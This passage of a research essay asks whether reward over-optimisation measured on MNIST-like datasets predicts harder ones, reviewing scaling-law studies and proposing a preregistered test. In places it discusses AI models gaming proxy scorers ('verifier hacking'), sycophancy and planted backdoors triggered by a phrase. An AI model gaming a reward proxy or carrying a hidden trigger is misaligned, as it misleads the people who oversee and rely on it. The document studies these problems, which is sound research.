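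On MNIST, this gave a robust accuracy of around 90%, with little difference between training and test images. On CIFAR-10, the network resisted attacks on almost all the training images but only 47% of the test images. Ordinary testing would have done little to reveal this weakness, because accuracy on unattacked test images was still about 87%. The paper describes the MNIST attacks as large and the CIFAR-10 attacks as mild, so weaker attacks don't explain the better result on MNIST. Someone who had worked only with MNIST could easily have concluded that this kind of training nearly solves the problem.

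Schmidt and colleagues explain the difference with two artificial kinds of data. In one, an image consists of $d$ numbers, each equal to about +1 or −1 depending on the class, plus normal noise with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of about $d^{1/4}$. A single labelled image is enough to train a classifier that errs on at most 1% of unattacked images. Resisting attacks takes many more, for reasons that a rough calculation makes clear:

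1. The classifier averages $n$ training images to estimate the class pattern, then multiplies a new image by this estimate, number by number, and adds up the results. The true pattern contributes about $d$ to this score.
2. Each number in the estimate also contains noise of about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$.
3. An attacker who shifts every number by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction can lower the score by roughly $\varepsilon d\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ when this noise is large.
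4. The attack fails if that is less than $d$, so $n$ must exceed about $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, which is proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$.

Random noise in a new image mostly cancels out in the sum, but the attacker's changes all shift the sum in the same direction. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning method can do much better on this data.

The number of pixels alone wouldn't explain the gap between the real datasets, because $\sqrt{d}$ is 28 for MNIST and 55 for CIFAR-10, only a factor of two apart. The other kind of artificial data, in which every pixel is exactly +1 or −1, as in a picture with only black and white, probably matters more. If the classifier first rounds each pixel to the nearer of these values, it undoes any change smaller than 1. For example, if an attacker lowers a pixel from 1 to 0.6, rounding restores it to 1. One training image is then enough even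 under attack.

MNIST pixels are mostly close to black or white, while CIFAR-10 photographs contain many intermediate values. When Schmidt and colleagues added a fixed thresholding layer to their MNIST network, it needed far fewer training images to become robust, but the same kind of layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Against moderately strong attacks on MNIST, the layer gave nearly the best robustness known at the time, even with no other change to the network or its training.

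The 47% was the best published result for CIFAR-10 in 2018, so it isn't a guide to what current methods achieve. Later theory also complicates the idea that more data closes the gaps. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proves that, on both kinds of artificial data, more training examples can widen the difference between how well adversarially trained and ordinary models generalise before eventually narrowing it. Experiments with linear regression showed the same pattern. This is a different gap from the one between training and test images, so the finding doesn't contradict the earlier result, but it does mean that a trend measured with little data can reverse as more is added.

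### A formula that fits several image datasets

Prediction error is a more encouraging precedent. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, trained networks of many sizes on varying fractions of six image datasets and three text datasets. For networks that had learned more than random guessing, the test error approximately followed

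$$\text{error} \approx A\,n^{-\alpha} + B\,m^{-\beta} + C$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $m$ the number of parameters. (These $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are unrelated to the coefficients for gold reward.) The full formula has one more adjustment, which makes the error level off at random guessing for very small networks or datasets.

They fitted the formula to each dataset separately, using 42 to 49 combinations of network and data size. On combinations left out of the fit, the average relative error was below 1%, with a standard deviation below 5%. They also predicted the errors of larger ImageNet combinations to within 4.5% on average, using only networks with at most a sixteenth of the full parameters, trained on at most an eighth of the images.

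The exponents differed between datasets. The table converts them into the increase needed to cut each term of the formula to a tenth.

| Dataset | $\alpha$ | Increase in data | $\beta$ | Increase in model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.66 | 33 times | 0.53 | 77 times |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.70 | 27 times | 0.51 | 91 times |
| ImageNet | 0.75 | 22 times | 0.61 | 44 times |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 0.93 | 12 times | 0.54 | 71 times |
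| Aircraft | 1.10 | 8 times | 0.83 | 16 times |
| DTD (textures) | 0.40 | 316 times | 1.16 | 7 times |

The exponents for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are within about a factor of two of each other, but estimates from textures would be badly wrong for any of them. The exponents for the three smallest datasets may be less reliable, because fits on those datasets extrapolated poorly when they relied on results close to random guessing.

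If a higher intrinsic dimension makes error fall more slowly as networks grow, ImageNet should need a bigger increase in model size than CIFAR-10, but it needs a smaller one. The constant $C$, the error at which the fitted curve levels off, may be part of the reason. It is about 19% for ImageNet and almost zero for CIFAR-10, and a curve with a higher floor usually needs a steeper exponent to pass through the same points. The floor is a property of the dataset and can't be estimated from an easier one.

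Of the four claims about what it means for a trend to hold, this is good evidence for claim 2 (the same formula on every dataset), although for prediction error rather than gold reward. It is mixed evidence for claim 3 (size has the same effect everywhere) and no evidence for claim 4, because every prediction went from small to large scale within one dataset. The six datasets did not include MNIST.

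The formula also can't describe error that falls and then rises, because Rosenfeld and colleagues required that the predicted error never rise with more data or parameters. On UCF101, the measured error rose slightly for the largest networks because they overfitted. In over-optimisation, gold reward similarly changes direction, rising and then falling, so the precedent is little evidence about the fall.

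### Using MNIST to isolate one cause

A toy dataset can be useful because it is artificial. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) studied how training requirements depend on a task's horizon, roughly how long an action takes to produce a reward. To isolate the effect of horizon, they turned MNIST into a reinforcement learning task, since two video games would differ in many other ways. At each step the policy sees a random digit, names it, and gets a reward of 1 if it is right.

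A label has no effect on later digits, so the natural horizon is a single step. Hilton and colleagues lengthened it by making the training algorithm credit each label with later rewards too. A reward $k$ steps later counts with weight $\gamma^k$, where

$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{2}{h+1}$$

and $h$ is the horizon, which they varied from 1 to 256. At $h = 1$, $\gamma$ is zero and each label gets credit only for its own reward. At larger $h$, it also gets credit for rewards that it could not have influenced, which are pure noise. If later rewards are independent, the variance they add is proportional to

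$$\sum_{k \ge 1} \gamma^{2k} = \frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2} = \frac{1}{4}\left(h - 2 + \frac{1}{h}\right)$$

For large $h$ this is almost a straight line. Training can compensate for more variance by averaging over proportionally more examples, so the number of digits the policy needs should also grow linearly with $h$. Hilton and colleagues counted how many digits the policies needed to reach 99% accuracy, and the results followed a line closely. The fit was worse for larger networks and short horizons. At the shortest horizons, the number of digits fell as $h$ grew, probably because the training settings were poorly chosen.

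They then looked at how the best model size depends on available compute. This usually follows a power law, where the exponent sets how fast the best size grows and the coefficient sets where the curve starts. Lengthening the horizon mostly changed the coefficient. The exponent also appeared to fall somewhat, but they couldn't measure it properly at long horizons because the larger models hadn't trained long enough.

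With a horizon of 1, MNIST has almost the same exponent as Dota 2, a complex video game. Yet a model of a given size needs about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 to make efficient use of compute. Extrapolating from MNIST would therefore have given roughly the right exponent but far too short a training time. A longer horizon is a plausible cause of this difference, but the MNIST task can't confirm it, because real games also require exploration and their steps aren't independent.

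Even the agreement between exponents calls for some caution, because Hilton and colleagues do not think their exact values are reliable. This is partly because they took snapshots from single training runs instead of tuning a separate run for each amount of compute. They mention a conjecture that careful measurement would give an exponent of about 0.5 in every domain, but consider their own results inconclusive.

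The experiment also included easy and hard modes of three simple games from the Procgen collection. Difficulty had no obvious effect on the exponents, and the two modes of a game usually resembled each other more than they resembled other games. Hilton and colleagues suggest that people call a task easy when a near-perfect score takes few resources to reach, which needn't affect how performance scales. This is some evidence that scaling trends transfer from easy to hard versions of one task. But the two modes of a game look very similar, so comparing them is more like comparing clean and noisy labels on one dataset than comparing images of digits with photographs.

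Scores on different tasks have no common unit, so Hilton and colleagues measured a policy's performance by the least compute needed to train any model in the same family to the same score. Gold rewards on different datasets have a similar problem, but this solution wouldn't transfer directly, because a policy can reach the same gold reward twice, once as the reward rises and again as it falls.

### Should a good method work on MNIST?

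Safety researchers disagree about how much weight MNIST results deserve. *Omniscaling to MNIST*, a post by one researcher, suggests dropping any new machine learning idea that doesn't apply to MNIST or fails when tried on it. The post argues that future AI systems may differ a lot from current language models, so a method that also works on a tiny, unrelated task is less likely to depend on some accident of today's models. MNIST experiments are also fast. The post's code trains 256 networks for ten passes through the data in 15 seconds on one A100.

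The author had been a core contributor to three safety projects in which MNIST helped:

- Gradient routing controls which parts of a network learn from which data, so that different parts specialise. The first successful test was on MNIST, a few hours after the idea came up. The team later extended the method to language models and reinforcement learning.
- A project on unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model, used MNIST to test whether a model's outputs reveal what it still knows. Two of the researchers trained a digit classifier to give almost the same outputs as one that had never learned the digits 2 to 9. It still relearned those digits much more easily than the other classifier did. Experiments on language models then gave essentially the same result.
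- A project on subliminal learning found that a language model could pick up a preference for a particular animal by training on number sequences that another model had generated. The team reproduced a version of this with MNIST classifiers, which suggested that the effect was not peculiar to language models.

All three projects used MNIST to show that an effect could occur. None used it to predict the size of that effect in a language model, and each supported its claims with further experiments on larger models.

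The post concedes that its assumption does not always hold. Good learners exploit patterns specific to their domain, language has structure that MNIST lacks, and some properties appear only in large models. According to the post, success on MNIST is not enough, and anyone presenting such results should explain how the method would work on a real system.

A commenter objects that MNIST is a bad choice even for a first test. It is so easy that something close to logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, can solve it, so networks trained on it often do nothing interesting. Many good ideas start working only above some minimum scale, and researchers who rely on MNIST will discard them. Many other ideas work only on easy datasets such as MNIST and, in the commenter's view, CIFAR. The commenter thinks MNIST is mainly useful for checking that a program isn't badly broken. Training on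 slightly harder datasets takes hardly any longer, because MNIST is too small to keep a modern graphics processor busy. A reply suggests Fashion-MNIST and Tiny ImageNet.

There are examples of both problems. The thresholding layer of Schmidt and colleagues worked on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, while the weighting method that Kumar and Levine tested helped on CIFAR-10 but, in one setting, not on MNIST. The post describes how its author, by thinking about MNIST, rejected the idea of explaining a whole neural network by reverse-engineering its operations. A small network might classify digits accurately without containing any algorithm that people would find meaningful, and the author assumed that the same would be true of language models. That doesn't follow if language models do more interesting things than digit classifiers.

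Much of the disagreement depends on how often good and bad ideas pass the test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of ideas would work on a large model, and that 80% of these pass on MNIST, along with 40% of the rest. An idea that passes then has an 18% chance of working, compared with about 4% for one that fails. The test is well worth running, although most of the ideas that pass will still fail later. If only 40% of the good ideas passed too, the result would carry no information. Neither side gives figures for these rates, and we can't estimate them from three successful projects, because we don't know how many good ideas the same test discarded.

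### Safety scores that track general capability

A benchmark can also measure something other than what its name suggests. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked whether models do better on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable in general.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and rescaled each test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They used the first principal component, the weighted combination of test scores that varies most between models, as each model's capability score. It accounted for 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. For image classifiers, they used accuracy on ImageNet as the capability score.

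| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | answers that people would prefer, as judged by a language model | 78.7% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| ImageNet-A | classifying naturally difficult photographs | 97.9% |
| Gradient-based attack on ImageNet | robustness to small, deliberate changes | −41.8% |

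For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Around half the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability, so a developer could raise these scores just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 40% as low. With 26 models, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation above 39% or below -39% about once in twenty tries, so small correlations here are little evidence of whether a benchmark is related to capability.

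Researchers describe both image tests as measuring adversarial robustness, and Ren and colleagues applied them to the same kind of model. The more accurate classifiers did better on the naturally difficult photographs but tended to do worse against the gradient-based attack, the kind Schmidt and colleagues used. Whether robustness seems to improve with capability therefore depends on the test.

Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, gives a clear example of how a score can mix two quantities. The Brier score is the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, so lower is better. For the probability that an answer is right, it splits into two parts:

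$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(a_c - c)^2\right]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[a_c(1-a_c)\right]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

where $c$ is the stated confidence and $a_c$ the share of answers at that confidence that are right. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always states 80% confidence. Its Brier score is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Another model is right 60% of the time and always states 60%, which makes it perfectly calibrated, but its score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. The Brier score favours the first model because it is more accurate. Across image classifiers, Ren and colleagues found a 98.5% correlation between accuracy and the Brier score, but only 15.2% for a measure based on the calibration error alone.

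The final gold reward in an over-optimisation experiment has the same weakness, because it combines two separate results, the height of the peak and the size of the fall after it. Suppose the gold reward peaks at 2.0 and then falls to 1.5 with one reward model, but rises to 1.0 and stays there with another. Ranking the two by final gold reward puts the first ahead, even though only the first led to over-optimisation. On an easy dataset, where almost any reward model is accurate, a high final score would be weak evidence of robustness.

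These correlations describe models available in 2024. Ren and colleagues expect them to change with new training methods, and recommend checking them regularly. They think some older language benchmarks may once have measured something distinct from capability and later stopped doing so. When the correlation is high, a better score is not evidence of progress beyond what greater capability would have brought, though the safety property can still be important.

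### What this means for over-optimisation on MNIST

An over-optimisation experiment on MNIST alone can reasonably support these conclusions:

- **A mechanism can cause over-optimisation.** Suppose a reward model trained only on thin digits leads to a fall in gold reward as the generator draws thicker ones, and the fall disappears when the researcher adds thick digits to the training data. This would show that missing data can cause the decline. It wouldn't show that missing data causes most declines in language models.
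- **The code works.** With a few possible outputs, a researcher can calculate the KL divergence and the results of best-of-n exactly, then compare them with the program's estimates. A check like this would reveal the limits of the KL estimate that Coste and colleagues used.
- **A universal claim is false.** If somebody claims that the 2022 formulas describe the gold reward on every dataset, one carefully measured MNIST curve with a different shape is enough to refute this. A flat curve is much weaker evidence against the claim that the gold reward always falls eventually, because the peak may lie beyond the end of the run.

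We can't assume that a KL budget set on MNIST is safe for a harder task, even if the same formula holds on both. In the earlier reinforcement learning example, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the gold reward peaked at about 20 nats. Suppose those coefficients came from MNIST and we set the budget at 20 nats. The table uses invented values to show what happens if the harder dataset has a larger $\beta$.

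| $\beta$ on the harder dataset | True peak (nats) | Share of the peak gain left at 20 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 20 | 100% |
| 0.50 | 7.4 | 82% |
| 0.67 | 2.7 | none |

A $\beta$ two-thirds higher than on MNIST is enough to remove the entire gain. A difference of that size would not be surprising, since training requirements differed by a factor of 2,000 between MNIST and Dota 2.

The reward model size needed on a harder task is no easier to predict. One good measurement on the harder task might be enough to correct the size trend if only its coefficient changed between datasets, but the exponent may change too. Rosenfeld and colleagues found fairly similar model-size exponents for CIFAR-10 (0.53) and ImageNet (0.61), yet swapping them changes the predicted error term by a factor of about 1.7 over a thousandfold increase in parameters.

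Results on MNIST also can't establish how much a mitigation will help on other datasets. Even between language experiments, how much ensembles helped depended on whether the reward models shared their errors. Before relying on a result from MNIST, it helps to ask which property of the dataset makes the mitigation work. The thresholding layer depended on pixels being nearly black or white, so a researcher who knew this could have predicted its failure on CIFAR-10 without training a network.

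## How could the question be tested directly?

The most direct test would use measurements on easy image datasets to predict the gold curve on a harder one, then measure that curve. The design proposed below combines published methods for every part of this experiment. Its sample sizes and thresholds are only suggestions.

### The task and the gold scorer

On every dataset, the task would be to draw a picture of a named class, such as a seven, a coat, a frog or a church. MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet would be reasonable choices, with ten classes per dataset and all pictures resized to 32 × 32 pixels.

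For each dataset, people would pick the better picture of the class from pairs of generated pictures. A large network trained on these choices would be the gold scorer, and would label the much bigger sets of pairs used to train the proxies. The gold scorer should have different pretraining from the proxies, since a closely related model may share their errors.

The gold scorer also needs checking against human judgements on new pairs of pictures. With 800 comparisons, an agreement rate of about 75% has a margin of error of 3 percentage points. Some of the pairs should come from the end of the search, because a scorer that is accurate on ordinary pictures may be badly wrong about highly optimised ones.

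Intrinsic dimension and classification accuracy may not reflect how hard the preferences are to learn, so ranking the datasets by difficulty requires a direct measurement. One option is to train the same small network on each dataset and count how many comparisons it needs to agree with the gold scorer 80% of the time.

### The proxies and the search

Combining five proxy sizes, five amounts of data and five random seeds gives 125 proxies per dataset. The range Aouad and colleagues used, 600 to 300,000 comparisons, is a good starting point for the amounts of data. Each proxy should be trained separately, and every training set should cover all ten classes, so that the variety of the data doesn't grow with its quantity. The smallest proxies have to be small enough to make mistakes on MNIST.

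Many image generators turn random noise into a picture, so best-of-n means generating pictures from n noise samples and keeping the one with the highest score. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025) ran this kind of search on ImageNet. It selected pictures by standard evaluation metrics and describes the results as a proof of concept. A metric can't reveal over-optimisation if it both selects and evaluates the pictures, so the test proposed here needs a separate proxy to select them.

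One pool of $N$ pictures is enough to estimate the gold reward at every n up to $N$. Rank the pictures from the lowest proxy reward to the highest, and let $g_i$ be the gold reward of the $i$-th. In a random draw of n pictures, picture $i$ wins if it is in the draw and the other n − 1 all rank below it. Averaging over all possible draws gives

$$R(n) = \sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, g_i$$

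With four pictures and n = 2, for example, the weights from lowest to highest are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Gao and colleagues used an unbiased estimator of this kind because it is less noisy than repeatedly drawing n samples.

Every proxy can score the same pool, so enlarging the grid doesn't require more pictures. But when n equals the size of the pool, the estimate depends on a single picture. A hundred pools of 60,000 pictures, or 6 million pictures per dataset, would bring the standard error at the end of the curve to about 0.1 standard deviations. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) reports that Infinity-2B, a text-to-image model, generates a picture in 0.8 seconds. At that speed, 6 million pictures would take 56 days on one processor. Pictures of 32 × 32 pixels should take much less time.

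If the generator often repeats a picture, the usual KL formula for best-of-n gives too high a value. Beirami and colleagues propose an alternative estimator and test it on toy distributions with 10 to 10,000 possible outputs.

### A peak beyond the end of the search

A short search can easily miss over-optimisation. If the best-of-n formula holds with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$ (invented values), the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta) = 5$, or 25 nats.

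| n | d | Gold reward | Share of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.04 | 42% |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.84 | 74% |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 2.16 | 86% |
| 2 × 10¹¹ | 5.00 | 2.50 | 100% |

An experiment that stopped at n = 1,000, or even at n = 60,000, would show no over-optimisation. At 0.8 seconds per picture, one processor would need about 5,000 years to reach the peak.

Fitting a formula doesn't solve the problem, because the predicted peak depends heavily on the formula chosen. A quadratic in $d$ and the logarithmic formula can fit about equally well, as they did for the win rates of Rafailov and colleagues. Suppose the quadratic in the table is correct, and we fit the logarithmic formula to it at n = 10 and n = 1,000. The two curves differ by at most 0.02 standard deviations between those points, and by only 0.09 at n = 60,000. But the logarithmic formula puts the peak at about 5,000 nats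 instead of 25. Telling the formulas apart at n = 60,000 would take roughly 500 pools, or 30 million pictures.

It is therefore better to include some proxies that are bad enough to peak early, such as small ones or ones trained on few or noisy labels. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold reward will have fallen 5% below its peak by n = 60,000 only if the peak comes before about n = 2,200. If a curve is still rising at the end, the researcher should record its peak as "later than 10 nats" rather than as absent.

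### Confounders and controls

**Different scales.** The researchers can standardise gold scores as Gao and colleagues did, but they should use the starting policy's standard deviation within each class. Otherwise, if sevens generally score far higher than eights, the spread between classes would make every gain look small.

Even so, a gain of one standard deviation may be easy on one dataset and impossible on another where most pictures are already near the maximum. A further control, which takes little extra work, is to select pictures from the pools by gold reward instead of proxy reward and calculate the same curve. Dividing the proxy's curve by this one gives the share of the possible gain that selecting by proxy reward achieves.

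If proxy and gold rewards are jointly normal, this share equals their correlation at every n. If the share falls as n grows, the proxy is doing worse among the top pictures than it would if the rewards were jointly normal. In the example above, with normally distributed gold rewards, the share would fall from 68% at n = 10 to 57% at n = 1,000. A falling share could give early warning of over-optimisation while the gold reward is still rising.

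Generators might differ in quality between datasets, for example by drawing almost perfect digits but mostly unrecognisable churches. Stopping training early on the easier datasets can even this out, so that people recognise the same share of pictures from each dataset, say 70%. Using two generators per dataset would also help, since the two generators in RewardDance benefited very differently from larger reward models.

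The gold scorer may itself be exploitable. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* compares several scoring models and describes how a search can overfit to a scorer's biases, which it calls "verifier hacking". A search guided by attractiveness may ignore details of the prompt, while one guided by prompt agreement may let visual quality drop. Part of that comparison selected the best of only 195 pictures (4.3 nats), so it would be wise to check the gold scorer well before the end of a long search.

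*Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) suggests using search to find a scorer's weaknesses and then training a more robust scorer on the results. Before the main experiment, one could search for pictures that the gold scorer rates highly, have people judge the highest-scoring ones, and retrain the scorer on their judgements. This may not be enough, because Nguyen and colleagues kept finding new fooling images on MNIST after many rounds of retraining.

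People should therefore also compare pictures selected at n = 1,000 with pictures selected at n = 60,000. With 800 such comparisons, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points, so the test would detect a clear decline but could miss a slight one.

**Image size.** Resizing every image to 32 × 32 makes the datasets equal in image size, but it also removes detail from the ImageNet photographs, which changes the task. One could also enlarge the MNIST and CIFAR-10 images to 64 × 64 and repeat part of the grid. If enlarging them changes the gold curves, image size explains some of the difference between datasets.

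### Varying difficulty within one dataset

Even with these controls, digits and photographs differ in many ways besides difficulty. It would help to make a single dataset harder step by step, by adding label noise or classes.

An experiment should test both random flips and Bradley-Terry noise, because they can affect a proxy differently. The random flips that Coste and colleagues used affect close and one-sided pairs alike, while the Bradley-Terry noise that Aouad and colleagues used mostly changes the labels of close pairs. Suppose picture a is better than b, b is better than c, and the better picture wins each of these comparisons 75% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model then implies that a beats c 90% of the time. With random flips, a beats c only 75% of the time, so no set of scores can match all three rates exactly.

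A researcher could vary the number of classes by using 2, 10, 50 and 100 classes from CIFAR-100. If the total is fixed at 100,000 comparisons, ten classes get 10,000 each and a hundred classes get 1,000 each. The researcher should therefore run the series twice, once with the total fixed and once with the number of comparisons per class fixed, to separate the effect of more classes from the effect of less data per class.

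These variants also supply more levels of difficulty. For the same range and scatter, the 95% interval for the slope of a straight line is about 4.5 times as wide with three evenly spaced levels as with five. A prediction for ImageNet based only on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 would be very uncertain.

### Writing down the predictions first

After measuring the easier datasets, the researchers would publish their predicted gold curves for ImageNet, with intervals, before running the search on it. They could base the predictions on anything a developer could measure without optimising, such as the proxies' accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pairs. They should also register a simple baseline, for example that ImageNet will have the same coefficients as CIFAR-10, because a more complicated rule is useful only if it predicts better than the baseline.

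*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, October 2026) shows how this kind of preregistration can work. Canale asked how much training it takes to bring an unwanted behaviour below a fixed rate as models grow, and modelled that amount as $aN^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is the model's size. If $\alpha$ is below 1, the training compute needed grows more slowly than the model. Canale registered the protocol, the analysis code and the rules for classifying results before examining any outcomes, but did not register a numerical forecast for each behaviour.

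One part was a reanalysis of public data on text classifiers trained to resist attacks, with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. The compute needed to reduce the attacks' success rate to 10% grew as $N^{0.60}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and the 95% interval for the exponent is 0.42 to 0.78. When the largest classifier was left out of the fit, the compute it needed still fell within the fit's 95% prediction interval.

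The other part was a pilot on Qwen2.5 language models. The models had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters for the first three behaviours in the table, and up to 14 billion for the backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase.

| Behaviour | Exponent for compute | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | grows more slowly than the model |
| Risky stated dispositions, such as seeking power | 0.48 | grows more slowly than the model |
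| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated view) | 0.89 | undetermined |
| Planted backdoor, trigger known | 1.01 | undetermined |
| Planted backdoor, trigger unknown | could not be estimated | undetermined |

The clearest failed prediction was for sycophancy. A fit that excluded the 72-billion-parameter model predicted that it would need less training than it did in its one registered run, which took between 2,048 and 4,096 examples. After seeing this result, Canale added two runs with other random seeds. Both needed only 128 to 256 examples, which was inside the predicted interval, so the miss was probably due to the seed. Canale reported the extra runs as a deviation and kept the registered analysis as the main one. An over-optimisation test should plan several seeds on the hardest dataset from the start, even though runs on that dataset take the most compute.

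Canale could not calculate an exponent for the backdoor when the trigger was unknown, because training removed it at only one of five model sizes within 4,096 examples. The result for false answers depended on how Canale set the target. Larger models started with fewer false answers, so they needed a smaller reduction to reach a fixed rate. When the target was instead half of each model's starting rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 for the fixed target to 0.57, both calculated the same way, and the classification became undetermined. The choice of scale for gold rewards could similarly change a conclusion, so the registered plan should specify it.

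Canale also proves that if a quantity is a sum of several power laws with positive coefficients, a single power law fitted to small models will predict too low a value for large ones. Suppose a proxy's error is $N^{-0.5} + 0.1N^{-0.1}$, with $N$ measured in multiples of the smallest proxy. The error falls from 1.10 at $N = 1$ to 0.163 at $N = 100$. A power law through these two points predicts 0.024 at $N = 10{,}000$, but the true value is 0.050, because the second term shrinks more slowly and now makes up most of the error. Reporting the slope between each pair of neighbouring sizes, as Canale recommends, would show the trend flattening.

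### What would count for or against each claim

The registered plan should include a margin within which two trends count as the same, and a category for results too uncertain to classify. Otherwise, researchers could present "no significant difference" between MNIST and ImageNet as agreement when the experiment was too noisy to detect a difference.

| Claim | Support | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
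| 1. The gold reward rises and then falls on every dataset | a rise and a later fall on every dataset, with people agreeing that the final pictures are worse than those at the peak | a gold reward that falls from the start, or that still doesn't fall under a much stronger optimiser |
| 2. The same formula fits everywhere | fits up to n = 1,000 predict the curves up to n = 60,000 on every dataset, better than rival formulas do | predictions that miss in the same direction for most proxies on some dataset |
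| 3. Model size and data size have the same effect everywhere | the slopes of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ against the logarithms of proxy size and data size differ by less than 20% between datasets, with the whole interval inside that margin | a difference whose whole interval lies outside the margin |
| 4. Easy datasets predict hard ones | the ImageNet curves fall within the registered intervals, and the predictions beat the baseline | curves outside the intervals, or predictions no better than the baseline |

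A curve that is still rising at n = 60,000 would leave claim 1 undetermined. Reinforcement learning could then push the generator further, but the resulting curve would need a separate fit.

Measuring the gold reward lost by stopping at the predicted peak is too easy a test of claim 4 under best-of-n. In the earlier example, where the peak was at about n = 1,400, stopping anywhere between roughly n = 120 and n = 30,000 loses less than 5% of the gain, so even a poor prediction would often pass. The researchers should repeat the test with reinforcement learning, which can optimise a policy much further past its peak.
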